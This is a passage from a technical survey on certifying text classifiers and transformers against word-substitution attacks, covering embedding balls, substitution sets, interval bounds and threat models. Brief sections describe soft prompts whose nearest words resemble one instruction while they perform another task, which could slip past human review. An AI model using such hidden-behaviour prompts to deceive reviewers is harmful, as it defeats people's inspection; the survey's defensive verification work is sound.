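The exact radius of the ball lies between the two distances. It is larger than the lower one because the verifier uses approximations, and smaller than the upper one because a point that matches no word may change the prediction at a shorter distance than any word does. In the invented example, the exact radius is 75% of the distance to "bad", so even a perfect verifier could certify only that much.

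The table does not separate these two causes. On Yelp, the certified radius falls by 85% as layers are added, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word stays about the same. This suggests that looser approximations cause much of the drop, but the deeper models may also have label-changing points closer to the original embedding.

The certified radius depends heavily on the verifier, so a small radius is weak evidence that a model is fragile. For the three-layer Yelp model, interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number, certified an average radius of 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The linear method certified a radius about 100 million times as large for the same model.

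Ten texts are also a small sample, and the word search counts every word that changes the prediction, whether or not the correct label should change as well. A word at a distance of 1.005 might be an antonym that the model classifies correctly or a harmless word that it gets wrong. Only such an antonym would set the upper limit on a useful radius.

When two words may change, there are too many combinations for a full search to be practical, so Shi and colleagues report only certified radii. On Yelp texts of at most 16 words, the radii averaged 0.290 for models with one layer, 0.078 for two layers and 0.035 for three.

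The radii can also indicate how much a prediction depends on each word in a text, whichever words are inside the ball. A small radius suggests that the prediction depends heavily on that word. Shi and colleagues divided each radius by the norm of the word's embedding and used the result to pick out the most and least important words in 100 SST texts. They then measured how far human sentiment ratings of those words were from neutral. The average distance was 0.57 for the words with the smallest scaled radii and 0.01 for those with the largest. Choosing words by the size of the model's gradient separated the two groups much less, with averages of 0.47 for the most important words and 0.40 for the least important.

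### Transformer verifiers up to 2026

Later work has extended certification to deeper models and tightened the bounds. Ataei (2026) reviews existing transformer verifiers in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* and points out that none of them guarantees a limit on how far its bound may be from the true worst case. If certification fails, the user cannot tell whether the model is not robust or the bound is too loose.

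Ataei bounds how far the output of a single attention head, one of several that run in parallel in each layer, can move when its inputs vary within balls around the normalized vectors it reads inside the network. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bound was tighter than standard linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The result does not certify a classifier's label, and it is not about word embeddings.

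The paper also shows that the threat model affects how hard it is to find the exact worst case for an attention head. The problem is NP-hard if the query (the vector at the position whose output the head is computing) and one other vector can both vary within boxes. If each position has a finite list of candidates instead, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case.

The reason is that a head's output is a weighted average. In any chosen direction, it has the form Σ eˢʲhⱼ / Σ eˢʲ, where sⱼ measures how strongly the head attends to position j and hⱼ is the value at that position in the chosen direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of eˢʲ(hⱼ − λ) is positive. With the query fixed, each term depends on only one position, so the algorithm can pick the best candidate at each position separately. It then repeats this for every candidate query. With 20 positions and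 nine candidates at each, it needs about 1,500 attention scores, although there are 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible texts.

This shortcut does not work for a whole transformer. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on all the words, so the best candidate at one position depends on the choices at the others. But for a single head, the discrete form is easier to certify exactly than a box.

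Exact verification of a whole transformer is possible if the model is small and researchers replace softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) use sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative that they can encode exactly as an optimization problem. They tested it on lane-departure warnings for cars, where the inputs are measurements such as vehicle speed. Such data has no gaps like those between words, so the method's success does not show how useful a ball is for text.

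*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bound on products for text classifiers. When x and y range from −1 to 1, a second valid bound is xy ≥ x + y − 1, which is exact at x = y = 1, where the earlier bound is loosest. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. BuFFeT, the paper's method, has a fast version that chooses one of the two bounds for each product by a simple rule, and a slower version that searches for the weights that give the best bound on the margin.

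The BuFFeT experiments covered transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers, for one changed word and p = 1. At six layers, BuFFeT's slower version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues' method, and its fast version up to 1.8 times. With one layer there was little or no gain. Finding a radius for the six-layer SST model averaged 974 seconds with the slower version and 11 seconds with Shi and colleagues' method.

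Even this improvement is small compared with the distances between words. On Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp model, the average certified radius for p = 1 was 0.284, while the nearest word that changed the label was 15.041 away. Increasing the radius by a factor of 3.6 would bring it to about 1.0, though this comparison is rough because the two papers used different models.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao argue that a certified radius can relieve concern about synonym attacks within the ball, but acknowledge that the ball may contain few meaningful words, which limits its practical value for text. They suggest combining BuFFeT with regions built around meaningful words.

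For large language models, some researchers use statistical estimates instead of proofs. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates whether changes within a ball preserve a model's classification. Such an estimate can help monitor a model, but it does not certify that every point in the ball keeps the same label.

### Checking which words are inside

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, write that most work on language models uses arbitrary radii and often overlooks whether the ball contains synonyms or other meaningful replacements. To check this, they find the largest certified radius for a sentence when every word may change, with p = ∞, and compare it with the largest distance from the relevant words to their substitutes. The sentence passes only if the radius is at least as large as this distance.

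The embeddings are also trained to make passing more likely. For each pair of words at straight-line distance D, the training objective adds a penalty of αD if the words are related and max(0, m − D) if they are not. The first penalty pulls related words together, and the second pushes unrelated words at least m apart. These penalties correspond to the lower and upper limits on a useful radius, respectively. The classifier then trains on the fixed embeddings.

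Changing the norm between training and verification preserves the limit on how far apart related words can be, but weakens the limit on how close unrelated words can be. The p = ∞ distance is never larger than the straight-line distance, so related words that are close in training are also close in verification. But a straight-line distance of m only guarantees a p = ∞ distance of at least m/√d, so unrelated words can be much closer than m in verification.

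The first task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a sentence describing them in US census data. The substitutes were the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", all within a distance of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A model with eight transformer blocks passed the check on 90% of 50 sentences, while one with ten blocks passed on only 12%, although both had a test accuracy of 88%. Chen and colleagues note that the larger model may be harder to verify or may really respond to gender. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, a three-block model passed the check on 50% of the sentences.

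| Work | Largest text model or part | Certified ball | Comparison with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers | one or two positions | nearest label-changing word, for one position |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhao | 6 layers, and TinyBERT with 4 | one position, p = 1 | warning that few meaningful words may lie inside |
| Ataei | single heads of GPT-2 small | vectors inside the network | not applicable |
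| Chen and colleagues | 10 blocks | every position, p = ∞ | 50 nearest neighbours of chosen words |

Chen and colleagues need a radius of 3 × 10⁻⁴, less than a hundredth of the 0.043 that Shi and colleagues certified on Yelp in the same norm. The smaller radius still covers 50 neighbours of each chosen word because training has moved those words so close together. Other methods can handle longer texts without this training. According to Chen and colleagues, DeepT, a 2021 verifier based on zonotopes (symmetric regions with flat sides), already handled longer sentences with every word changing. DeepT can also certify lists of synonyms.

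The weak point of Chen and colleagues' check is the choice of substitutes. They take the nearest neighbours in the trained embedding, so the same distances define the ball and determine which words it has to cover. A list written without reference to those distances would be a stricter test. The neighbours of toxic words also include word fragments and words with other meanings. One pair in the paper is a racial slur and "monkey", at a distance of 0.0036. If a comment is toxic only because of the slur, replacing the slur with "monkey" may make the comment harmless, which would change the correct label.

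## Deciding whether points that match no word matter

A classifier looks up each typed word's embedding in a fixed table, so typing can only produce vectors from that table. A certificate for an embedding ball has to cover every vector in the ball, so it can fail because of a vector that no typed word produces. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the threat model, and the answer depends on how inputs reach the model.

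### Failing because of a vector nobody can type

In the invented example, the score first reaches zero at (0.75, −0.75), where there is no word. "Bad" lies a little farther in the same direction, so the failure at least points towards a real word. Suppose instead that the vocabulary contains only "good", "great" and "fine". A ball around "good" needs a radius of 2.24 to contain both substitutes. All three words have positive scores, so the classifier is right on every text that anyone can write, but the ball certificate still fails because the lowest score in the ball is 1.5 − √2 · 2.24 ≈ −1.67.

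In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) distinguish two kinds of robustness. A model has local continuous robustness if its prediction is the same at every vector in the ball, and local discrete robustness if its prediction is the same at every vector in the ball that is the embedding of an actual text. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but not the reverse. With the three-word vocabulary, the classifier has discrete robustness at every radius but continuous robustness only at radii below 1.06.

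La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call the continuous version linguistically inconsistent. A small pocket of misclassified points that match no word can stop a certified region from growing, even if all the words beyond the pocket are safe. A non-convex region could go around the pocket, but they note that such regions take a lot of computation and that nobody uses them in practice.

The objection concerns only failed ball certificates. A successful one still holds for every word in the ball.

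### The alternative in "The King is Naked"

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's wider objection applies to word lists as much as to balls, because both allow only word-for-word changes. A certificate for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller". They propose instead to test whether a model handles linguistic rules.

Their definition starts from an oracle, an idealized reader who always solves the task correctly and rejects texts to which the task does not apply, such as a recipe submitted as a film review. A linguistic rule R turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts that the oracle accepts. Let p be the model's performance on the task and p′ its performance on the new texts. The model is τ-semantically robust for R and s if

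E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over S′ and τ is a small tolerance. The rule may change the correct label. One of their rules, shallow negation, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and a robust model has to change its prediction accordingly.

The definition uses an average, so it does not give a certificate. If p is an accuracy of 0.90 and τ is 0.05, a model may misclassify 15% of the new texts and still pass. The model has to classify all of them correctly only when p = 1 and τ = 0.

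La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates with known labels and filled them with words from short lists. For example, "This thriller movie is not very bad" counts as positive. Other templates mixed praise with criticism or used sarcasm. The researchers trained 20 small networks of each of four types, with about 40,000 parameters per network, on short film reviews with two labels. The networks classified about 90% of ordinary test reviews correctly. On the templates they did no better than guessing, with average accuracy of 40–48% for negation, 47–55% for mixed sentiment and 47–56% for sarcasm.

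The researchers then trained networks with interval bound propagation to keep their predictions constant on balls with p = ∞. The table gives average accuracy on the templates:

| Network | Phenomenon | Ordinary training | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | negation | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Fully connected | mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% | 28% |
| Fully connected | sarcasm | 51% | 43% | 44% |
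| Convolutional | negation | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Convolutional | mixed sentiment | 48% | 54% | 45% |
| Convolutional | sarcasm | 48% | 64% | 17% |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that robust training does not help with these phenomena and sometimes hurts, but their figures are less uniform than that. Convolutional networks improved on negation by a statistically significant margin, and for sarcasm at radius 0.001 the standard deviation across the 20 networks was 40 percentage points.

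Other changes had clearer effects. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised one type of recurrent network's accuracy on negation from 48% to 64%, but barely helped fully connected and convolutional networks. BERT, a much larger transformer pre-trained on unlabelled text, reached 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm without any such examples. The researchers suspect that pre-training matters more than depth, since a very deep recurrent network without pre-training scored only 58% on negation.

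None of these experiments tests whether points that match no word matter. The training balls had a radius of at most 0.01 in an embedding with a diameter of about 3.17, and the study did not compare them with networks trained on lists of word substitutions. A certificate based on such a list would also not cover the change from "the movie was good" to "it is false that the movie is good". The results show that neither threat model should replace a test of language understanding, but they do not help anyone choose between the two.

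Later work discusses the criticism but doesn't settle it. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification that Kwiatkowska co-wrote, repeats it and presents it as a critique of robustness to word substitution. Casadio and colleagues accept that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They still certify continuous regions, but they build them around sentences with similar meanings and report how many unseen sentences fall inside.

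### What a wider proof gains

A proof that covers a whole ball does not depend on a word list. Researchers only need to compute a distance to check whether the proof covers a synonym that a list omitted.

The proof can also cover words added to the model's vocabulary later. Suppose developers add "superb" to the invented model at (0.3, 0.2) and leave everything else unchanged. It is 0.36 from "good", within the certified radius of 1.06, so the existing certificate covers it. The certificate also holds if the developers round the embeddings to save memory, as long as each rounded vector stays inside the ball. But if they retrain or round the later layers, they change the function that the proof is about, and the certificate no longer applies.

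The usefulness of certifying points that match no word depends on the size of the ball. Many certified radii for transformers are far smaller than the distances between words, and a ball that contains no other word now may not contain any words added to the vocabulary later.

A model's behaviour between words could also help explain its behaviour at words, though *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. A transformer is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them may be jagged and hard to predict.

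*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, including La Malfa, 2025) reports more regular behaviour than this suggests. The researchers gave language models weighted averages of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, its answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" grew. The model treated every blend as a fruit. But when asked for the most common colour, several models answered "green" for intermediate blends, although the colours for the original words were red and yellow.

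The colour result matters most for certification. A model can give the same acceptable answer at two words but a different answer at points between them, in a region where its behaviour is smooth and seems meaningful. A proof that has to cover the whole line segment between the words would fail, even though both words are safe. The examples cover only straight lines between related words, so they do not establish that models behave smoothly throughout a ball.

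### Inputs that arrive as vectors

Anyone who runs their own copy of a model with public weights can bypass the lookup table and supply vectors directly. But they can also change the weights or ignore the output, which no certificate about inputs can prevent. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* proves that learned input vectors are strictly less powerful than full fine-tuning, even though embedding space is more expressive than text. For example, the vectors cannot change how the model distributes its attention among the parts of the content. A threat model that limits someone who holds the weights to an embedding ball therefore leaves out their stronger option, which is to change the weights.

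Knowing a model's weights does not by itself let an attacker choose the vectors the model receives. An attacker may study public weights and then send text to a service that runs the same model. The weights make it easier to find a harmful text, but the service still converts that text into vectors using its own embedding table.

Users of soft prompts also supply vectors. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that developers place before the embedded text to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) found that soft prompts generally reproduce a chosen pattern of next-word probabilities more closely than text prompts do, because their vectors do not have to match tokens. Some patterns remained out of reach. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, warn that people cannot currently read soft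 prompts, so attackers could use them to manipulate deployed models.

A service that loads soft prompts made by others faces this risk, and a ball around the words of the user's text does not cover it. The soft prompt occupies additional positions, so the threat model must state which vectors are allowed there. A ball around a trusted soft prompt would cover slight tampering or storage errors, but not replacement with an entirely different prompt.

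Models that take images alongside text are a more common case. In many of them, an encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, which enter the language model together with the word embeddings. The user controls these vectors through the pixels. If the encoder increases distances by at most a factor of L, all images within a distance δ of the original produce vectors within Lδ of the original vectors. With L = 5 and δ = 0.01, a certificate with a radius of 0.05 around the original vectors covers all of these images.

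That ball may also contain vectors that no image produces, so a certificate can again fail because of an unreachable point. This is hardly a problem for balls around pixel values, because although image files usually store only 256 brightness levels per colour, every point between two levels is very close to a valid image.

### Prompts that resemble one text and act like another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether people can understand a soft prompt by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest word. They chose 62 texts, including task instructions, random sentences and a piece of program code. For each text, they trained a soft prompt to perform an unrelated classification task while staying close to the text's embeddings. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and kept its weights fixed.

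The prompts performed almost as well as soft prompts trained without the extra condition, with average accuracy 0.6% to 2.3% lower in relative terms across five classification datasets. The nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on four of the datasets and by 86% on the fifth. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, even though its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts.

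Khashabi and colleagues also tested texts that correctly described the task. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, about as much as with the irrelevant texts. The drop was smaller in larger models. On film reviews, it was 1.2% with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest.

These results are often surprising because a vector can be very far from its "nearest" word. The researchers defined the nearest word as the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector, meaning the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In the invented example, the vector (20, 10) has a dot product of 50 with "great", 40 with "fine", 10 with "bad" and 0 with "good". It therefore translates to "great", although it is 20.1 away from that word. The model's score is −8.5 for the vector and 0.5 for "great".

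The training did penalize straight-line distance from the chosen text, so the learned vectors may have been much closer than in this example. But Khashabi and colleagues measure the match by word overlap, not distance, so their results cannot be compared with a certified radius. The match also depended on prompt length. Overlap fell below 60% with only four tokens, while prompts of 14 tokens or more could match the text almost perfectly. An attacker who can only shift one word's embedding slightly has far less freedom.

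The study shows that a vector's nearest words poorly predict how a model will treat it. A company that checks a soft prompt by reading its nearest words could approve one that does something else. Khashabi and colleagues illustrate this risk with a system for ranking job applicants. The study does not show that labels change within any particular distance of a real word. A valid ball certificate guarantees that no vector inside the ball changes the classifier's label, whatever text the vector resembles.

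Later work suggests that soft prompts end up far from every word when nothing in training keeps them close to one. Bailey and colleagues found that they occupy different regions of embedding space from natural language. The project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes one prompt that makes a model's answers more concise. Its closest words, which include "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.09, whereas the synonym lists of Ye and colleagues require at least 0.8. One prompt is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that such vectors lie well outside any ball meant to hold synonyms.

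Researchers have also found better ways to read soft prompts. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model to describe them in words. For five-class classification tasks, the descriptions contained 80% of the class names on average. On a broader mix of tasks, the model also produced descriptions that could be used as written prompts, and these kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance overall.

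So the vectors carry readable information about their task, even though the nearest words don't reveal it, but text does not capture everything they do. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) examined a soft prompt of 256 vectors that improved a model's mathematics, mainly by making it check intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same did not reproduce the change. If an attacker can submit vectors, a certificate that covers only texts therefore cannot replace one that covers vectors.

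### A rule based on the attacker's interface

The threat model should describe the set of inputs the attacker can submit, in the form in which they submit them. The proof may still use a relaxation of that set.

| What the attacker controls | What to certify | What a failure at an off-vocabulary point means |
|---|---|---|
| Text | a substitution set | robustness to text changes remains open |
| Vectors, but not the weights | the region of vectors the interface accepts | the model is vulnerable |
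| Images and text | allowed images combined with allowed texts | the model is vulnerable only if an allowed image produces the vector |
| The weights | no certificate about inputs is enough | nothing about this attacker |

Even if attackers can submit only text, developers who expect to add words may prefer to certify a ball, because they can reuse the proof as long as the ball contains the new words' embeddings.

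Suppose a website sends each comment as text to a filter that labels it toxic or harmless. Users cannot produce vectors that match no word, so the operator should certify a substitution set. If a verifier that uses a ball or a box finds a misclassified vector that matches no word, the operator should record the result as "unknown" and try a tighter method. Publishing the filter's weights would not change this, because users would still submit text. But if customers could upload soft prompts, the operator would need a certificate that also covers those vectors.

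For an open-weight classifier, the answer depends on who runs the model. A company that runs it behind a text interface is in the same position as the operator of the hosted filter. People who download the model can change their copy however they like, so the company cannot guarantee that any label will stay the same on that copy.

In a third arrangement, a phone app computes the embeddings and sends only vectors to the company's server. An attacker who tampers with the app can send vectors that match no word, so these points now matter. If every legitimate input is text, the server can replace each vector with the nearest word embedding before classifying. This limits attackers to words again, so a substitution set is sufficient. It does not work for soft prompts, which would stop functioning if the server replaced their vectors with words.

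Suppose a filter labels posts with a picture and a caption. A word list for the caption does not cover changes to the picture, and a ball around the caption's word embeddings is not guaranteed to contain the vectors that the image encoder produces. The operator should define the allowed changes to the picture in pixels, keep the word list for the caption, and prove that the label stays the same for every combination of allowed picture and caption changes.

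Certifying the picture and the caption separately does not rule out an attack that changes both. Suppose a positive score means a post is harmless, and a harmless post scores 1.5. If the worst allowed change to the caption lowers the score by 1, and so does the worst allowed change to the picture, either change alone leaves a score of 0.5, so both certificates hold. An attacker who makes both changes can lower the score to −0.5.

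## Enclosing a substitution set in a continuous region

The operator of a text filter needs a proof for a substitution set, but such a set is usually too large to check text by text. Many provers therefore enclose the embeddings allowed at each position in a continuous region and bound the classifier's score over these regions. For a text with ten changeable positions, five options at each and 300 numbers per embedding, a prover that uses boxes stores 6,000 numbers instead of scoring 9,765,625 texts.

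The region also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so the proof can fail even for a classifier that classifies every allowed text correctly. How often this happens depends on the shape of the region, the network, and how tightly the prover bounds each layer.

### The triangle and the square

In the invented example, the hull of "good", "great" and "fine" is a triangle, and the box is the square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates. The lowest value of the score 1.5 − x + y on the triangle is 0.5, at "great", so the hull is certified. On the square the lowest value is −0.5, at the corner (2, 0), so certification fails. That corner combines the first coordinate of "great" with the second coordinate of "good", and no word has this embedding. The lowest score on a ball around "good" that reaches both substitutes is even lower, about −1.7.

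The box usually fits much more loosely in real embeddings. The convex hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions, however many coordinates each embedding has. If the embeddings have 300 coordinates, the box around the same words normally extends in all 300 dimensions and has 2³⁰⁰ corners, nearly all of which mix coordinates from different words.

For some scores the hull loses nothing at all. Every point u in the hull is a weighted average of the words' embeddings:

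u = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

If the score f is linear, then f(u) = λ₁f(v₁) + … + λₖf(vₖ), a weighted average of the words' scores, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. If f is concave, f(u) is at least as large as that average, so the same bound holds. For example, a linear classifier with four classes is correct when the smallest of its three margins is positive. Each margin is linear, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave, so the hull is exact for this classifier too.

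A prover can use this fact without constructing the hull, because it needs only the score of each word to find the minimum of a linear score.

Most networks are neither linear nor concave. Suppose the score for the same three words is

max(|x − 1|, |y − 1|) − 0.5

The score equals 0.5 at all three words, but at (1, 1), the average of their embeddings, it is −0.5. A small ReLU network can compute this score exactly, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The classifier is correct for every allowed word, but certification fails over the hull and over every larger convex region. A complete verifier would not help, because (1, 1) is a real counterexample inside the hull.

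### Three places to lose a proof

After choosing a region, the prover still has to bound the score over it. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer. In a linear layer, the lower bound on an output uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both bounds.

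These intervals ignore connections between numbers. Consider a third score for the three words:

0.5 + ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x)

On the square, x and y are never negative, so the score is 0.5 + y and its lowest value is 0.5. Interval bound propagation finds that ReLU(x + y) lies between 0 and 4 and that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. It then combines the lowest value of ReLU(x + y) with the highest value of ReLU(x) and gets a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5. No single point produces both values, because the first needs x = 0 and the second needs x = 2.

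The proof fails at a different step for each score in the table below. The table lists each score's lowest value over the three words, over the triangle and over the square, followed by the lower bound from interval arithmetic on the square.

| Score | Words | Hull | Box | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(\|x − 1\|, \|y − 1\|) − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 − x + y | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
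| 0.5 + ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

We can call the drop from words to hull "hull loss", the drop from hull to box "box loss", and the drop from the exact minimum over the box to the computed bound "propagation loss". Tighter bounds on later layers reduce propagation loss, and a different coordinate system or a closer-fitting region reduces box loss. To reduce hull loss without changing the network, the prover has to split the list and prove the claim for each part separately. In the table's first example, even the pair "good" and "great" fails, because the score is −1/6 at (4/3, 2/3) on the segment between them. The prover therefore has to check those words one at a time.

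Attention is especially prone to propagation loss. Jia and colleagues compute an upper bound on a word's attention weight by giving that word its highest attention score and all other words their lowest. With two words whose scores both range from 0 to 1, the upper bound for each is e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The real weights always add up to 1, but the two bounds add up to 1.46, and the bounds computed for later layers have to cover the case where both weights are at their upper bounds at once.

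### Drawing the box later

If the network's first layer processes each word separately, a prover can compute that layer's output for every allowed word and draw the box around those outputs instead of around the embeddings.

Suppose such a layer turns (x, y) into p = y − x and q = x + y. "Good" stays at (0, 0), "great" moves to (−1, 3) and "fine" moves to (1, 3). The first example's score is now 1.5 + p. In the box around the new points, p is at least −1, so the lowest score is 0.5 and the certificate succeeds. If the prover keeps the same network but draws the box around the original embeddings and sends the intervals through the layer, p can be as low as −2 and the bound is −0.5 again.

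Jia and colleagues added a layer of this kind to their classifiers. It applies a learned linear transformation and ReLU to each word's fixed GloVe vector. If φ(w) is the result for the word w, the box at position i has these limits in coordinate j:

lower limit = min φ(w)ⱼ and upper limit = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i)

The researchers trained the whole network to minimize a weighted combination of its ordinary error and an upper bound on its worst-case error over the box. This tends to make the layer arrange the word vectors so that a box fits them well, and it also made the intervals smaller than those around the original GloVe vectors.

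To test how much the layer contributes, Jia and colleagues trained two other versions of the convolutional network for film reviews, one without the layer and one with the box drawn before the layer. Neither version exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set, while the full method reached 74.2% on the test set. The 22-point difference is approximate because the two sets contain different reviews. The second version is the more informative comparison because it changes only where the prover draws the box.

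The prover must eventually use a box. Once a layer combines several words, its output depends on the choice at each of their positions, so the number of outputs to compute is the product of the numbers of choices at those positions.

### How much the relaxations cost in practice

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the difference between those two measures is an upper limit on the share of texts that are robust but go uncertified because of hull loss, box loss and propagation loss combined. Jia and colleagues measured both accuracies on 1,000 IMDB reviews and on all 9,824 test examples of SNLI, an entailment dataset. Each table cell gives accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy, in percent.

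| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Random substitutions added | Training for certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | averaged word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB | convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB | recurrent (LSTM) | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI | summed word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI | with attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

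For the networks in the last column, the relaxations prevent certification of at most 2.3% of the texts. The same method proves almost nothing about the other networks. On SNLI, the attention network trained with random substitutions withstands the attack nearly as often as the one trained for certification, but its certified accuracy is only 1.4%, compared with 72.4% for the latter. A box is therefore a good enough description of a word list for a network that has learned to tolerate the whole box, but not for most other networks.

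Training for this tolerance lowered accuracy on unaltered text. The convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 89% with ordinary training to 81%, and the simpler SNLI network's fell from 83% to 79%. The certified IMDB network scored only 86% even on the reviews it had trained on. Making it deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds during training might. Training works better if the box grows gradually from the original word vector to its full size. Using the full box from the start reduced certified accuracy by 5 points.

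Jia and colleagues also suggest that interval bounds may be loose for recurrent networks, whose long chains of calculation can amplify any slack. Loose bounds at test time can explain only part of the gap between the two networks. The recurrent network's two figures in the table are only 1.7 points apart, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy to 64.7% at most, still well below the convolutional network's. Loose bounds may have done more harm by misdirecting training.

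Certifying 1,000 reviews with the convolutional network took 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. However, one pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

### Comparison with exhaustive checking

If the attacker may change only two or three symbols in a short text, researchers can run the classifier on every variant and learn the true robust accuracy. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for film reviews from SST and news stories from the AG News dataset. One attack replaced words with synonyms from a paraphrase database, and the other imitated typing errors by replacing characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard.

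A box around the embeddings suits a substitution budget badly, because it includes texts in which every symbol changes at once. Huang and colleagues therefore enclose the whole text in a different region. With a budget of one, they take the convex hull of the original text's vector x₀ and the vectors p of all texts with a single substitution. For a budget of R they stretch this hull away from x₀ by a factor of R, so each corner p moves to

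x₀ + R(p − x₀)

The stretched region, called a simplex, contains every text with up to R substitutions. A text with r changes is a weighted average of the r corresponding corners, each with weight 1/R, and x₀, which gets the remaining weight. The number of corners does not depend on the budget R. The method computes the first layer's outputs at each corner, records the lowest and highest value of each output, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

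The table compares small convolutional networks trained in four ways. Adversarial training uses texts altered by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose substitutions, while data augmentation uses texts with random substitutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered texts, under the HotFlip attack, and after an exhaustive check of all allowed substitutions. Each text can have up to three substitutions for SST and two for AG News.

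| Training | SST, words | SST, characters | AG News, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 |
| With interval bounds | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

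Exhaustive checking shows that the adversarially trained character model for SST has a true robust accuracy of 25.8%, about 49 points below its accuracy under attack. Judged by the attack alone, it seems about as robust as the model trained with interval bounds. A large gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can therefore come from a weak attack instead of a loose relaxation. In one example, HotFlip found no harmful typing error, but the model's prediction changed when "seen" became "sern" in "you've seen them a million times".

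Huang and colleagues report that interval verification certifies nearly as many texts as exhaustive checking does for the networks trained with interval bounds. The bounds were very loose for the other networks, which matches the pattern in Jia and colleagues' results.

For word substitutions, the benefit over adversarial training was much smaller, at 1.9 points of true robust accuracy, and the model lost 3.3 points on unaltered texts. The attacker also had far fewer options, with at most 5,136 texts in a word-level set, compared with 1,436,026 for typing errors in SST. Interval verification takes two passes through the network for either set, while exhaustive checking takes one pass per text. Checking a few thousand texts exhaustively is still practical, and it gives the exact answer.

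All these networks had a single convolutional layer and at most three further layers. Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen with depth, so the close agreement may not hold for larger models.

### Making the box smaller

Synonyms may lie far apart in an embedding, which makes the box around them large. Huang and colleagues tested this by switching from GloVe to counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. The number of texts that interval verification could certify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for ordinary training and a budget of one substitution.

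In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that the width of the interval for each class score is at most a network-dependent constant times the width of the input box. They therefore train the embeddings to keep the box around each word and its synonyms small, penalizing the sum over coordinates of the largest distance between the word and any of its synonyms.

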